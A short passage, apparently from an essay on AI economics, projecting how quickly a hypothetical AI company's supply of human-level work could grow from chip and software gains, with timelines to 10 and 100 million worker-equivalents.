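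The hypothetical system, by contrast, would start with far too few hours to sell. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the company's chips grew at that rate and software made them another 3.2x more productive each year, its supply of human-level work would grow more than tenfold a year. Starting from 400,000 workers, it would reach 10 million, a tenth of US knowledge workers, in about 1.4 years and 100 million in 2.3 years. If the company used the software gains to build stronger models instead, only the extra chips would add workers, and it would take 2.7 years to reach 10 million and 4.6 years to reach 100 million.
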